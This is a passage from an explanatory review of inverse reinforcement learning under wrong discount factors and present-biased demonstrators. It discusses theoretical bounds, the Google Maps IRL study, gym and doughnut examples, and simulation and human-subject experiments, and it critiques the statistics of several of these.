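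However, the count is the same for every gamma above 0. To show that a policy still counts at a higher gamma, the proof changes the rewards in each state by the same amount for every action. This also works for a lower gamma, because the definition doesn't limit the size of the rewards. A learner with a short horizon can always explain patience by making the distant reward large enough. So a short horizon restricts the learner only if something else limits the rewards, like the maximum of 10 in the example. One of the two methods in the experiments has such a limit.

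### The bound

Xu and colleagues then bound the loss from using the learned policy instead of the demonstrator's, with both evaluated at the true reward function and the true gamma. Write h₀ for the true planning horizon, 1/(1 − gamma), and h for the one the learner assumes, which is no longer than h₀. With high probability, the loss is at most

2 × Rmax × h² × √(L/2N) + Rmax × (h₀ − h).

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward and N is the number of state–action pairs in the data. L is the logarithm of a number that grows with the number of states, the number of relevant policies and the confidence required.

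The first term is the estimation error, which comes from having limited data. It grows with the square of the assumed horizon and shrinks as data accumulate. The second term is the optimisation error, the cost of planning for the wrong horizon, and it falls to zero as the assumed gamma approaches the true one. Suppose the true gamma is 0.99, there are 10,000 state–action pairs, and L is 10 throughout, a value chosen for illustration. In multiples of Rmax, the bound is then:

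| Assumed gamma | Horizon | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 98 | 98.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.1 | 95 | 96.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 90 | 94.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 17.9 | 80 | 97.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 447 | 0 | 447 |

The total is lowest at a horizon of about 11 steps, far below the true horizon of 100. The best horizon grows with the square root of the amount of data, so reaching 100 would take about 800,000 pairs.

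These numbers show the shape of the trade-off but not its size. Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, so neither a policy's value nor its loss can exceed 100 × Rmax. The bound rules out almost no possible losses at a gamma of 0.9, where the optimisation error alone is 90 × Rmax, and none at 0.99.

The derivation of the estimation error also has gaps. In the main text, the error shrinks as N grows, but the proof in the appendix gives an error threshold that grows with the square root of N. Xu and colleagues reply that errors above this threshold become less likely with more data, but at a fixed level of confidence the threshold itself matters. The proof also measures error only where the estimated policy takes an action that the demonstrator would not. Their estimate copies the demonstrator in observed states and leaves the others blank, so this error is always zero, and the proof never counts mistakes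 in unobserved states.

Also, the proof shows only that some reward function compatible with the estimated policy is close to the true one. An algorithm may return a different compatible function, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so the case for short horizons depends mainly on their experiments.

### Experiments in grid worlds

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of small environment, all with nine actions per state and a 10% chance of moving at random:

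- *Gridworld-simple* has 10 × 10 cells, four of which are goals with a reward of 1.
- *Gridworld-hard* has 15 × 15 cells and six goals.
- *Objectworld-linear* has 10 × 10 cells and ten coloured objects, with a reward of 3 or 1 for standing on an object, depending on its colour.
- *Objectworld-nonlinear* has the same layout, but the reward can be 1, 0 or −1, depending on which colours are nearby.

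The experiments used ten random environments of each kind and two IRL methods. Linear-programming IRL finds rewards, limited in size, that make the demonstrator's action in each observed state better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. For this method, the true gamma was 0.99. Maximum-entropy IRL finds rewards that make the learned policy encounter each feature of the environment as often as the demonstrator does, but otherwise behave as randomly as possible. This method doesn't discount, so the variable was the number of steps it planned ahead, with a true value of 20.

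The amount of data is the number of observed state–action pairs divided by the number of states, so 50% means 50 pairs on a 10 × 10 grid. It can exceed 100% because demonstrators revisit states. Each learned policy's score is the number of states in which its action differs from the demonstrator's.

For both methods, the best horizon was shorter than the true one in all four tasks and at every amount of data. With scarce data, errors fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply. With plentiful data, linear-programming IRL made few errors even at a very low gamma and made more as gamma increased, while maximum-entropy IRL still needed a somewhat longer horizon.

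The best gamma was high when data were very scarce, fell with a moderate amount, and rose again as data increased further. The bound predicts the later rise but not the high value when data were very scarce. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few observations, a long horizon is worth the risk of overfitting because it lets the learner work out what to do in states near the ones it has seen.

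In practice nobody knows the best gamma in advance, so the researchers chose it by cross-validation. They learned rewards from 80% of the data at each of 20 values of gamma between 0 and 0.99, and kept the value whose policy made the fewest errors on the other 20%. They compared this with an "oracle" that learned from all the data and chose gamma by checking the policy against the demonstrator in every state, including unobserved ones. In all four tasks, the policies chosen by cross-validation made almost as few errors as the oracle's, and clearly fewer than those learned with the true gamma. The results were similar for maximum-entropy IRL.

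The results are consistent, but some features of the experiments favour short horizons. In the two Gridworld tasks, the demonstrator heads for the nearest goal, which is sensible at almost any gamma, so planning too myopically does little harm. The linear-programming method also treats the future as ending whenever the demonstrator reaches an unobserved state, which distorts its calculations more when the horizon is long. For maximum-entropy IRL, Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations for each horizon and kept the total number of steps the same. A learner with a five-step horizon therefore saw four times as many starting points as one with a 20-step horizon, and some of its advantage may come from this variety. The experiments also included no gamma above the true one, so they can't show whether overestimating a person's patience is harmful.

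A shorter horizon does not help every algorithm. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) tried lowering gamma in methods that learn from a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of mediocre ones. Existing algorithms did much worse because the shorter horizon magnified their approximation errors. The algorithms had to be corrected before a shorter horizon could help.

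### Ten steps ahead in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL also uses a limited horizon, though of a different kind. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred travellers' preferences from the routes they took. The road network has about 200 million states, and they used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for evaluation. Their largest reward function has 360 million parameters, including a separate one for every stretch of road, and took 1.4 GPU-years of computing time, spread over many machines.

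The method assumes that a driver chooses among routes with some randomness for the first H road segments, then follows the best route to the destination. It becomes a standard maximum-entropy method when H is infinite and the Boltzmann-rational model when H is 1. A small H saves a lot of computation because simulating random choices over long distances takes much more computation than finding a single best route.

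Setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy method. The average car trip in the data had about 100 segments. Worldwide, the system's top route exactly matched the driver's 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, a relative improvement of about 16%. In tests in nine cities, the improvement for mopeds and other two-wheelers was about 24%.

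Little of this improvement comes from the choice of horizon. In the nine cities, the maximum-entropy method with the same kind of reward function matched 50.1% of car trips, and the best version with a limited horizon matched 50.3%. The lead over the next-best method for two-wheelers was similarly small. Barnes and colleagues call both differences statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The reduction in training time is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

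The study is also weak evidence for assuming a low gamma, because its model does not discount. A toll or traffic jam 50 segments away counts as much as one around the corner, and only the randomness stops after ten segments. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) presents an earlier method that ignores rewards beyond the horizon, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues study. Barnes and colleagues suspect that their ten-step version did well because it describes people better: drivers may consider many routes for the next few turns and only roughly plan the rest. If so, the shorter horizon helps by making the behavioural model more accurate rather than by preventing overfitting.

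### Imitating well with the wrong reward

These results are consistent with the theorem that even a slightly wrong gamma can lead to a badly wrong reward function. Xu and colleagues check whether the learned policy, computed with the gamma that the learner assumed, acts like the demonstrator in the same environment. It can do so even when the learned reward function is badly wrong.

In the extreme case, a learner with a gamma of 0 can still imitate a far-sighted, Boltzmann-rational demonstrator perfectly if it sets the reward for each action equal to the demonstrator's Q-value for that action. If a driver turns left because the hospital is on the left, the learner infers that turning left is rewarding in itself. This predicts the driver's behaviour perfectly until the hospital moves to the right, when the learner still recommends turning left. Linear-programming IRL could do so well at a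 low gamma with plentiful data because it could match the demonstrator's actions step by step without having to infer much about the demonstrator's goals.

At other values of gamma, the problem is less extreme but similar. Xu and colleagues show that if the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, every reward function that fits has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − gamma × (expected V of the next state) − penalty(s, a),

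where gamma is the value the learner assumed. V can assign any number to each state, and the penalty is zero for the demonstrator's action and zero or more for the others. The two terms with V are potential shaping, which can change behaviour at a different gamma. Because these rewards depend only on the state and the action, it can also change behaviour in an environment where actions lead to different places.

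Errors can be large even without any odd shaping. Suppose a demonstrator with a gamma of 0.99 attaches a reward of 2 to something ten steps away, which is worth 1.81 to them now. A learner that assumes a gamma of 0.9 needs a reward of 5.19 to explain the same choices. The table shows what happens if the reward is then moved closer or further away:

| Steps to the reward | Value to the demonstrator | Value to the learner, planning at 0.9 | Value to the learner, planning at 0.99 |
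|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 4.20 | 5.08 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 4.69 |
| 30 | 1.48 | 0.22 | 3.84 |

With a gamma of 0.9, the learner gets the value right only at the original distance. At two steps it would turn down an immediate reward of 3 that the demonstrator would take, and at 30 steps it would take an immediate reward of 1 that the demonstrator would turn down. Switching to the true gamma without learning the rewards again makes the value wrong at the original distance too, because heavy discounting no longer offsets the inflated reward. Anyone who reuses these rewards needs to keep the assumed gamma with them, and even then can rely on the pair only where the delays are about the same as the original.

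A learned reward can work well without describing what people value, as happened in Google Maps. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave that segment a large positive reward to cancel the penalty for private roads. This improved the recommended routes, although drivers had no special preference for that road. If someone corrected the map and left the reward in place, the system would probably send too many people that way.

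Barnes and colleagues also found that rewards learned in one region predicted routes less well in others. They attribute this to local preferences, but it could also happen if the learned rewards reflected peculiarities of one region's map.

Such errors matter most to people who want to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of economics that infers preferences from the same kind of data. Machine-learning researchers mostly want to train agents to behave like the demonstrators, while economists want to predict how people would respond to changes that have never happened. One study the paper describes estimated Danish car owners' preferences to predict the effects of lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol. Denmark has long had very high car taxes with little variation,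 so matching past behaviour was not enough. For a question like this, a horizon chosen only because it leads to good imitation could give a badly wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues propose learning gamma together with the reward function, since the demonstrator's horizon is usually unknown. But Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), who infer a separate horizon for each demonstrator in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, point out that even more reward functions fit the data when gamma must be learned too. Cross-validation doesn't show which reward function is right, because the held-out choices come from the same environment as the training data. It selects the gamma that gives the best imitation in that environment, which may be well below the demonstrator's own. To find out whether the learned rewards can be reused, a learner would have to test them on choices the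 person made in a different environment.

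## What does a learner infer from a present-biased person if it assumes consistency?

If a person discounts exponentially, a learner with the wrong discount factor is still right to assume that they keep to their plans. But a present-biased person may make a plan and then drop it, and a learner that assumes exponential discounting can't represent this change of mind. It has to conclude that the person wanted both to start the plan and to abandon it, or that one of these actions was a mistake.

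### Inverting the gym example

In the gym example, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. The naive person, who discounts hyperbolically, buys the membership and then goes home. A learner might assume that this person is an optimal exponential planner and set the reward for going home at 0.

Once the person has a membership, they prefer going home to exercising, so the learner must infer that exercising and its benefits are together worth at most 0. The person also bought the membership and never used it, so the learner must infer that buying is worth at least 0 in itself. Buying is actually worth −1, and exercising and its benefits are worth −16 + 30 × gamma, which is positive for any gamma above about 0.53 and equals 11 when gamma is 0.9.

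The learner could infer the correct price by giving a separate reward to going home with a membership. That reward would have to be at least 1/gamma, so the learner would conclude that the person enjoys going home with an unused membership. No matter how the learner divides up the rewards, buying and going home must be worth at least 0 in total. The true total is −1 at every gamma, so changing the discount factor doesn't help.

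The sophisticated person never buys a membership, so the learner infers that joining the gym and exercising is worth at most 0, although at a gamma of 0.9 it is worth 8.9. Here, lowering gamma below about 0.59 would make the true rewards fit the behaviour, but the learner would then expect the same extreme impatience in everything else the person does. The error about the value of exercise is also harder to notice, since someone who dislikes exercise would stay away from the gym too.

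An assistant that relied on these inferences would renew the naive person's membership and stop reminding them to exercise. It would never offer the sophisticated person a contract that fines them for skipping the gym, although they would gladly sign one.

### Why random noise doesn't account for the error

Most reward learners assume Boltzmann rationality, which already allows for some mistakes. But a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two actions takes the better one more than half the time, so the model doesn't fit the naive gym-goer, who makes the same mistake week after week.

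Suppose the naive person's choices are noisy too, with an alpha of 1. At the start, buying seems 1 better than going home, so the person buys 73% of the time. Once they have a membership, exercising seems 1 worse than going home, so they go home 73% of the time. A learner with unlimited data, the right alpha and a gamma of 0.9 can reproduce these frequencies exactly. To do so, it infers that buying is worth 1 and that exercising is worth 1 less than going home. In fact, buying is worth −1 and exercising is worth 11 more than going home. If the person is sophisticated, the learner infers the right value for buying but makes the same mistake about exercise. Assuming a different alpha only rescales the inferred values, so it can't correct a wrong sign.

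With limited data, a low alpha makes the learner more cautious. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that exercising is worth 11 more than going home or 11 less, and starts with even odds. At an alpha of 1, a single missed session moves the odds to about 60,000 to 1 against exercise. At an alpha of 0.1, one missed session moves them to only about 3 to 1, but ten missed sessions move them to about 60,000 to 1, because the learner treats each one as independent evidence. Present bias repeats the same mistake, so more data strengthens the wrong conclusion, whereas random mistakes would average out.

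Evans and colleagues give an example in which an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that assumes the agent is time-consistent infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, and it has to treat one of the three episodes as noise. Its predictions of the agent's future choices are also vague as a result.

To correct for people's errors, a learner also needs information about which way they tend to be wrong, and a model of random errors doesn't provide it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. Most people would guess that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. If the learner assumes random errors, that assumption gives it no basis for preferring this explanation to the opposite one, that the student overestimated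 the work and wanted to finish even later.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a learner gains from getting the amount of noise right without knowing the demonstrator's bias. The demonstrators were simulated and acted in small grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. Some were myopic, meaning that their discount factor was too low. One learner assumed that alpha, the parameter for the amount of noise, was 1. A second estimated alpha by first watching the demonstrator pursue four known reward functions, and a third knew the exact bias. The learner with the fitted alpha did better than the one with the default, but often much worse than the one that knew the bias.

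At a gamma of 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted the myopic behaviour closely, and the fitted alpha hardly varied across reward functions. The learner still did badly, because all the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well.

Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone unsure of alpha to err on the low side, since too high a value makes the learner overconfident. That is sensible, but a low alpha works by reducing how much the learner infers from the person's behavior, and at an alpha of 0 it infers nothing. The demonstrators in this experiment were impatient but consistent, so none of them abandoned a plan.

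### Doughnuts and kale

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) simulates agents whose preferences reverse. Each agent's behaviour comes from a fast, impulsive system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2, which have separate reward functions. The agent maximises system 2's reward minus a control cost, which is a constant psi times the system 1 reward it gives up.

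In the main example, the agent chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The doughnut gives system 1 a reward of 1 and system 2 a reward of −1, while the kale gives system 1 a reward of 0 and system 2 a reward of 1. If the snack is available immediately, the kale is worth 1 − psi and the doughnut is worth −1, so the agent picks the kale when psi is below 2.

Both systems discount exponentially, but system 1 discounts much faster, with a gamma of 0.6 against 0.99. Delay therefore weakens the temptation more than it weakens the reason to resist. If the snack comes one step later, the agent picks the kale when psi is below 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3, and with two steps of delay the threshold is about 5.4. Peysakhovich sets psi to 5, so the agent takes a doughnut within reach but prefers kale when both are two steps away. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same kind of reversal.

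Peysakhovich then put the doughnut and the kale on a grid. System 2's best plan is to take the shortest path to the kale. Starting from the corner, the agent does go to the kale, but it takes a longer path around the doughnut. How far it stays away depends on how it calculates the control cost. In the version that Peysakhovich calls naive, the calculation assumes that system 1 will get its way from the next step on, and the agent gives the doughnut a very wide berth. In the sophisticated version, the calculation uses what the agent will actually do, and the agent passes exactly one step away. (These labels describe system 1's expectations, so they don't match the naive and sophisticated gym-goers exactly.)

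For each version, Peysakhovich generated 50 noisy paths from every possible starting point and fitted three models by maximum likelihood. One model assumed a consistent agent, one assumed the naive version, and one assumed the sophisticated version. He gave the learners the true discount factors and plenty of data, so scarce data couldn't explain their errors.

The learner that assumed consistency concluded that both agents like doughnuts. Agents that start next to the doughnut eat it, and a consistent agent would do so only if it valued doughnuts. For example, if the kale is ten steps further on and gamma is 0.99, the doughnut must be worth at least 90% as much as the kale. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer the agent a doughnut when offering nothing would be better. This counts as a mistake because Peysakhovich treats system 2's rewards as the agent's true goals.

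When the learner used the right dual-system model, it found that only system 1 gains from doughnuts. The sophisticated model ranked the snacks correctly even when the agent was naive, but the naive model failed on the sophisticated agent much as the consistent model had. These results come from one grid with one set of parameters, so they show that the error can happen but give little evidence of how often it would.

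Peysakhovich also proposes a statistical test for dual-system behaviour based on the same likelihoods. A natural way is to fit the consistent and dual-system models to the same choices and see whether the dual-system model explains them much better. The paper doesn't say how much better the fit must be. This matters because the consistent agent is the special case where psi is 0, so the dual-system model can always fit at least as well.

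Such a test also needs choices that a consistent person would be unlikely to make. In the grid, the agent makes such choices when it avoids the doughnut from a distance but eats it when close. The sophisticated gym-goer who stays at home doesn't, but would if they turned down an ordinary membership and then accepted one at the same price with a fine for not exercising. A consistent person has nothing to gain from the fine, because they could exercise without it. Unless the person is exactly indifferent, no reward function with exponential discounting explains both choices. Evidence that people restrict their own options is therefore especially useful for detecting present bias.

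### Hyperbolic agents in a student study

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) applied a standard algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL, to the paths of hyperbolic agents. The agents moved through a 6 × 6 grid with a small reward nearby, a medium one further away and a big one furthest away, and they moved at random 20% of the time. Zatezalo then measured how closely the paths of biased and unbiased agents matched under the recovered rewards.

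For naive agents, the similarity fell from 39% at a k of 0.02 to 24.7% at a k of 0.1. For sophisticated agents, it fell from 42.6% at a k of 0.02 to 30.6% at a k of 0.2. It makes sense that naive agents are harder to learn from, since no consistent agent behaves like the naive gym-goer.

But the differences are hard to interpret. Exponential agents scored between 20.7% and 44.7%, depending on gamma, so time inconsistency may have added little to the effect of ordinary impatience. The measure is also crude, because it counts two points on a 6 × 6 grid as similar if they are less than about 2.3 cells apart.

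The thesis may also model the agents incorrectly. Its formula for their values takes the maximum over delays as well as actions. Taken literally, this would remove the discounting, because a positive reward is always worth most at a delay of 0. Zatezalo acknowledges that there was not enough time to adapt the model of Evans and colleagues fully, and that the agents may not reproduce time-inconsistent behaviour accurately. The thesis therefore gives at most weak support to the idea that naive agents mislead a consistent learner more than sophisticated ones do.

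### When a known bias helps

All these errors come from a wrong model of the person. If the learner knows the bias, a present-biased person can be easier to learn from than a consistent one. Suppose a learner knows that a gym membership costs 1 and that the benefits of exercise are worth 30, but doesn't know the unpleasantness of exercise, which is 16 on the same scale. An exponential person with a gamma of 0.9 buys a membership and exercises, which shows only that the unpleasantness is less than about 25.9. The naive hyperbolic person buys a membership but goes home without exercising. A learner that knows how this person discounts can infer from the purchase that exercise seemed worthwhile in advance, which puts the unpleasantness below 18, and from the skipped exercise that it no longer seemed worthwhile when the time came, which puts it above 15.

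In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues report that this happens with many kinds of bias. In their first experiment, they generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, and each reward could have four values, making 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew the demonstrator's bias exactly, watched up to 30 steps at a time and calculated the probability of each reward function.

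Three types of demonstrator were relevant to discounting. One had a low gamma, another counted rewards fully for a fixed number of steps and ignored later ones, and a third discounted hyperbolically. For every type of bias except one based on loss aversion, some strength of the bias made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did. With 30 steps of data, these differences were highly statistically significant. However, the comparison used the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

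Short-sightedness can help a learner infer rewards, as an example on a 5 × 5 grid shows. A rational agent always walks around a hole to reach a large reward, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so only this agent's behaviour reveals whether the smaller reward has any value.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated driving task. The driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The four possible reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars under all four. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

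| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward function | Similarity of the best single estimate to the truth | Return from planning with that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The probabilities are geometric averages, converted from the log losses in the paper. Guessing among four reward functions would give 25%, so the learner found out almost nothing from the driver with the longest horizon. The last two columns come from a second method, which returns a single estimate. A similarity of 1 means that the estimated reward weights are proportional to the true ones, and a return of 1 is the best possible. Even the poor estimate in the last row led to fairly good driving. The second method began its search from the true weights, which is impossible in practice, so its results are probably too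 favourable.

These experiments are less informative about present bias than they might seem. The agents with a low gamma are impatient but consistent. The hyperbolic agents value a reward R that is t steps away at R/(1 + ktR), an unusual rule under which larger rewards lose value faster. With k = 1, such an agent takes a reward of 2 now over a reward of 3 one step later, and still does so when both are ten steps further away. Under ordinary hyperbolic discounting with the same k, it would switch to the 3. The rule therefore gives steep discounting without this kind of preference reversal. Of the three types, the agents with a fixed horizon come closest to a present-biased person, because their plans can change as new rewards come within the horizon.

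### How accurate does the model of the bias have to be?

The advantage of a known bias disappears if the learner gets the bias badly wrong. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational could be worse than not watching the demonstrator at all. A learner that ignores the demonstrator gives each of the 64 reward functions a probability of about 1.6%. A learner with the wrong model can become confident in the wrong reward function and give the true one a far lower probability.

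Part of this damage may come from the fixed alpha of 10 that the Boltzmann learner used in the random environments, which makes it draw strong conclusions quickly. Based on Ghosal and colleagues' results, a fitted alpha would probably have done less harm, though it would still have left a large gap.

The learner often didn't need an exact model of the bias. If it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, in many cases it still did much better than with the Boltzmann model. It did better even when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, either a low gamma for a demonstrator with a fixed horizon or the reverse. This suggests that a rough allowance for short-sightedness is better than none.

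But the learner chose from only 64 reward functions, all with rewards on the same three states. That leaves little room for potential shaping, which is what makes even a slightly wrong gamma risky. A learner that has to consider every possible reward function might gain much less from a roughly correct model.

### What researchers have yet to test

The simulations date from 2018 to 2023, and experiments on people can't easily replace them. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can't choose a person's biases and have no independent way to find out the person's true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues got around the second problem in a small study by telling seven people which rewards to pursue. Deliberately slippery controls caused the participants' mistakes, and a fitted alpha helped the learner allow for them. This approach would be harder to use for present bias, because points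 on a screen are unlikely to tempt people the way a doughnut does.

The theory also has a gap here. Skalse and Abate's paper on non-exponential discounting leaves for future work the case where a learner assumes one discount function and the person uses another.

Newer research on imperfect demonstrators examines other kinds of error. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning a task. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that none is possible in other cases. They assume either that the person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero or that their behaviour approaches that of a Boltzmann-rational expert. Both assumptions imply that the person's choices improve with time, so later behaviour is a better guide to what they want. But a naive gym-goer who never learns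 from experience will still be going home after a hundred visits, and more such data would only make a learner that assumes consistency surer that the gym-goer dislikes exercise.

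## Can a learner infer preferences from someone who is inconsistent or ignorant?

When a person abandons a plan, a learner that assumes consistency can explain this only by odd rewards or random noise. Evans and colleagues (2016) let the learner also consider that the person might discount hyperbolically, hold false beliefs about the world, or both. The learner infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from the paths a person takes through a small map.

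### A model of a fallible agent

The model starts with a Boltzmann-rational agent, which is more likely to choose actions with a higher expected utility, EU. (Utility is the paper's word for reward.) To allow for inconsistency, the model adds a delay d, which counts the steps between the present and the action in question:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s', a', d + 1)

The first term is the utility of the action itself, discounted hyperbolically. The second is the expected utility of everything that follows, where s' is the next state and a' is the action the agent expects to take there. If k is 0, the delay makes no difference and the agent is consistent.

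The second term depends on how the agent predicts its own later choices. Both naive and sophisticated agents use a delay of 0 when they act. A sophisticated agent also predicts a' with a delay of 0, but a naive agent predicts it with a delay of d + 1.

The agent can also be ignorant of the state of the world. It assigns a probability to each possible state, such as a 90% chance that a particular restaurant is open. It plans with these probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule when it sees something new. The initial probabilities can be badly wrong, so the agent may walk towards a restaurant that has closed.

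### Working backwards from a path

Five things define a candidate agent: its utilities, its initial beliefs, its type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), k and alpha. After observing a path, the learner assigns probabilities to the candidates by Bayes' rule:

P(candidate | path) ∝ P(path | candidate) × P(candidate)

The first factor on the right is the product of the probabilities that the candidate would have made each choice along the path. The second is the prior, the candidate's probability before the learner has seen anything. Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors so that, for example, all values of k within a fixed range start out equally likely. To find the probability that a person prefers one restaurant to another, the learner adds the probabilities of all candidates with that preference, whatever their beliefs and biases.

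The researchers wrote the model in WebPPL, a language for programs that make random choices. From an observed result, WebPPL can infer which random choices probably led to it. One function in the program picks the agent's action from the expected utilities. Another calculates those utilities, and calls the first function to predict the agent's next action. The two functions call each other until the agent reaches a restaurant. To study a different bias, a researcher can change a few lines of the agent's program without changing the inference method.

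The learner considers only a limited set of values for each continuous quantity and tries every combination. It also stores intermediate results so that it doesn't repeat the same calculation every time a different path leads to the same street corner. Otherwise, the work would grow exponentially with the length of the walk.

### Three people on one map

In the paper's main example, someone is looking for a place to eat. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops. Evans and Stuhlmüller also wrote an online tutorial with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which has a similar map. On that map, the south doughnut shop is four steps from the start and the north one is five. The short route to the café goes past the north doughnut shop, and the long route goes past the noodle shop.

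Each meal has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now and regrettable afterwards. Suppose doughnuts give 10 and then −10, while the café gives −10 and then 20. With k = 1 and no noise, the options look like this from the start:

| Destination | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| South doughnut shop | 4 | 0.33 |
| North doughnut shop | 5 | 0.24 |
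| Café by the short route | 7 | 0.97 |
| Café by the long route | 9 | 0.82 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route. When she gets to the north doughnut shop, doughnuts are one step away and worth 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67. The café is three steps away and worth −10/4 + 20/5 = 1.5, so she stops for doughnuts.

Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows the short route would end at the north doughnut shop, so that route is worth only 0.24 to her, and she takes the long route and eats at the café.

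Alice's path is a mistake whatever she likes best. A consistent doughnut lover would have gone to the south shop, and a consistent café lover would have kept walking. The learner therefore infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. With the other numbers fixed, the café's later benefit must be between about 14.3 and 20.8.

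Beth's path also shows how her preferences relate to her discounting. If she cared little for the café, she would go straight to the nearest doughnuts. If she liked it very much relative to how strongly she discounts, she could safely take the short route.

Now suppose the noodle shop is closed. Carl is consistent, likes noodles and thinks the shop is open. He walks there, finds it closed and continues to the café, so he takes the same path as Beth.

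A learner can't infer how much Carl likes noodles from his path without information about how likely he thought the noodle shop was to be open. Suppose the café is worth 4 to him and each step subtracts 0.1. Going straight to the café is worth 4 − 0.7 = 3.3. If he tries the noodle shop first, he gets the value of noodles minus 0.5 if it is open, and 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 if it isn't. Trying it is worthwhile if noodles are worth more than 3.6 + 0.2/p, where p is his probability that the shop is open. This threshold is 3.8 if he is 90% sure, 5.6 if he thinks the chance is 10%, and 13.6 if he thinks it is 2%.

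Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, distinguishes basic preferences from derived ones. Carl's preference for the long route is derived from a liking for noodles and a false belief, so it would disappear if someone told him that the shop was closed, whereas Beth's would remain. An assistant that could tell the two cases apart would give Carl the opening hours and help Beth avoid the doughnuts.

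### Doughnuts twice, the café once

If a person eats doughnuts on two walks and visits the café on one, a learner that assumes consistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts. From the same three walks, the full model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. The walks are on slightly different maps, and the person reaches the café by Beth's long route.

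The long walk is hard to explain if the person prefers doughnuts, but a preference for the café can more easily explain the two doughnut meals. A naive person who prefers the café may give in on the way, and a sophisticated one may go straight for doughnuts when no route avoids them.

Still, 0.59 is not much above 0.5. If the prior favoured neither restaurant, the three walks moved the odds from even to only about 1.4 to 1. The probability also depends on how much noise the learner expects, and it rose when the researchers made very noisy behaviour less likely in the prior.

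### Do people draw the same conclusions?

To check these inferences, the researchers showed people the paths and asked how they interpreted them. The researchers assumed that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice's path, the explanations were that doughnuts had tempted the walker, that the walker wanted variety or preferred doughnuts, and that the café was too far away. Temptation got the highest rating for Alice's path, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's.

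The experiment shows that people find such explanations plausible when someone suggests them. But the earlier walks had already revealed the preference for the café, so the experiment tested how people explain a surprising choice rather than how they infer a preference.

The second experiment was harder because people saw one path and knew nothing about the walker's preferences or knowledge. Of the participants, 31 saw a version of Alice's path and 40 saw a version of Beth's in which the noodle shop was closed. They explained the path in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". Some people thought the walker in Alice's path didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or preferred the further one.

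The model and the participants agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation. This is a weak test, because there were only four categories and the fourth was for everything else. More interestingly, false beliefs and ordinary preferences both ranked above temptation. Evans and colleagues attribute the model's ranking to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires. Most naive people would go straight to the nearest doughnuts or walk past them, rather than take Alice's path.

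In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and judged which restaurant the person preferred, and 27 of them (54%) chose the café. The paper describes this as a majority, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points. But 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of this size. A 95% interval would be about plus or minus 14 points, from 40% to 68%. If everyone had guessed at random, the chance of at least 27 people choosing the café would have been about one in three.

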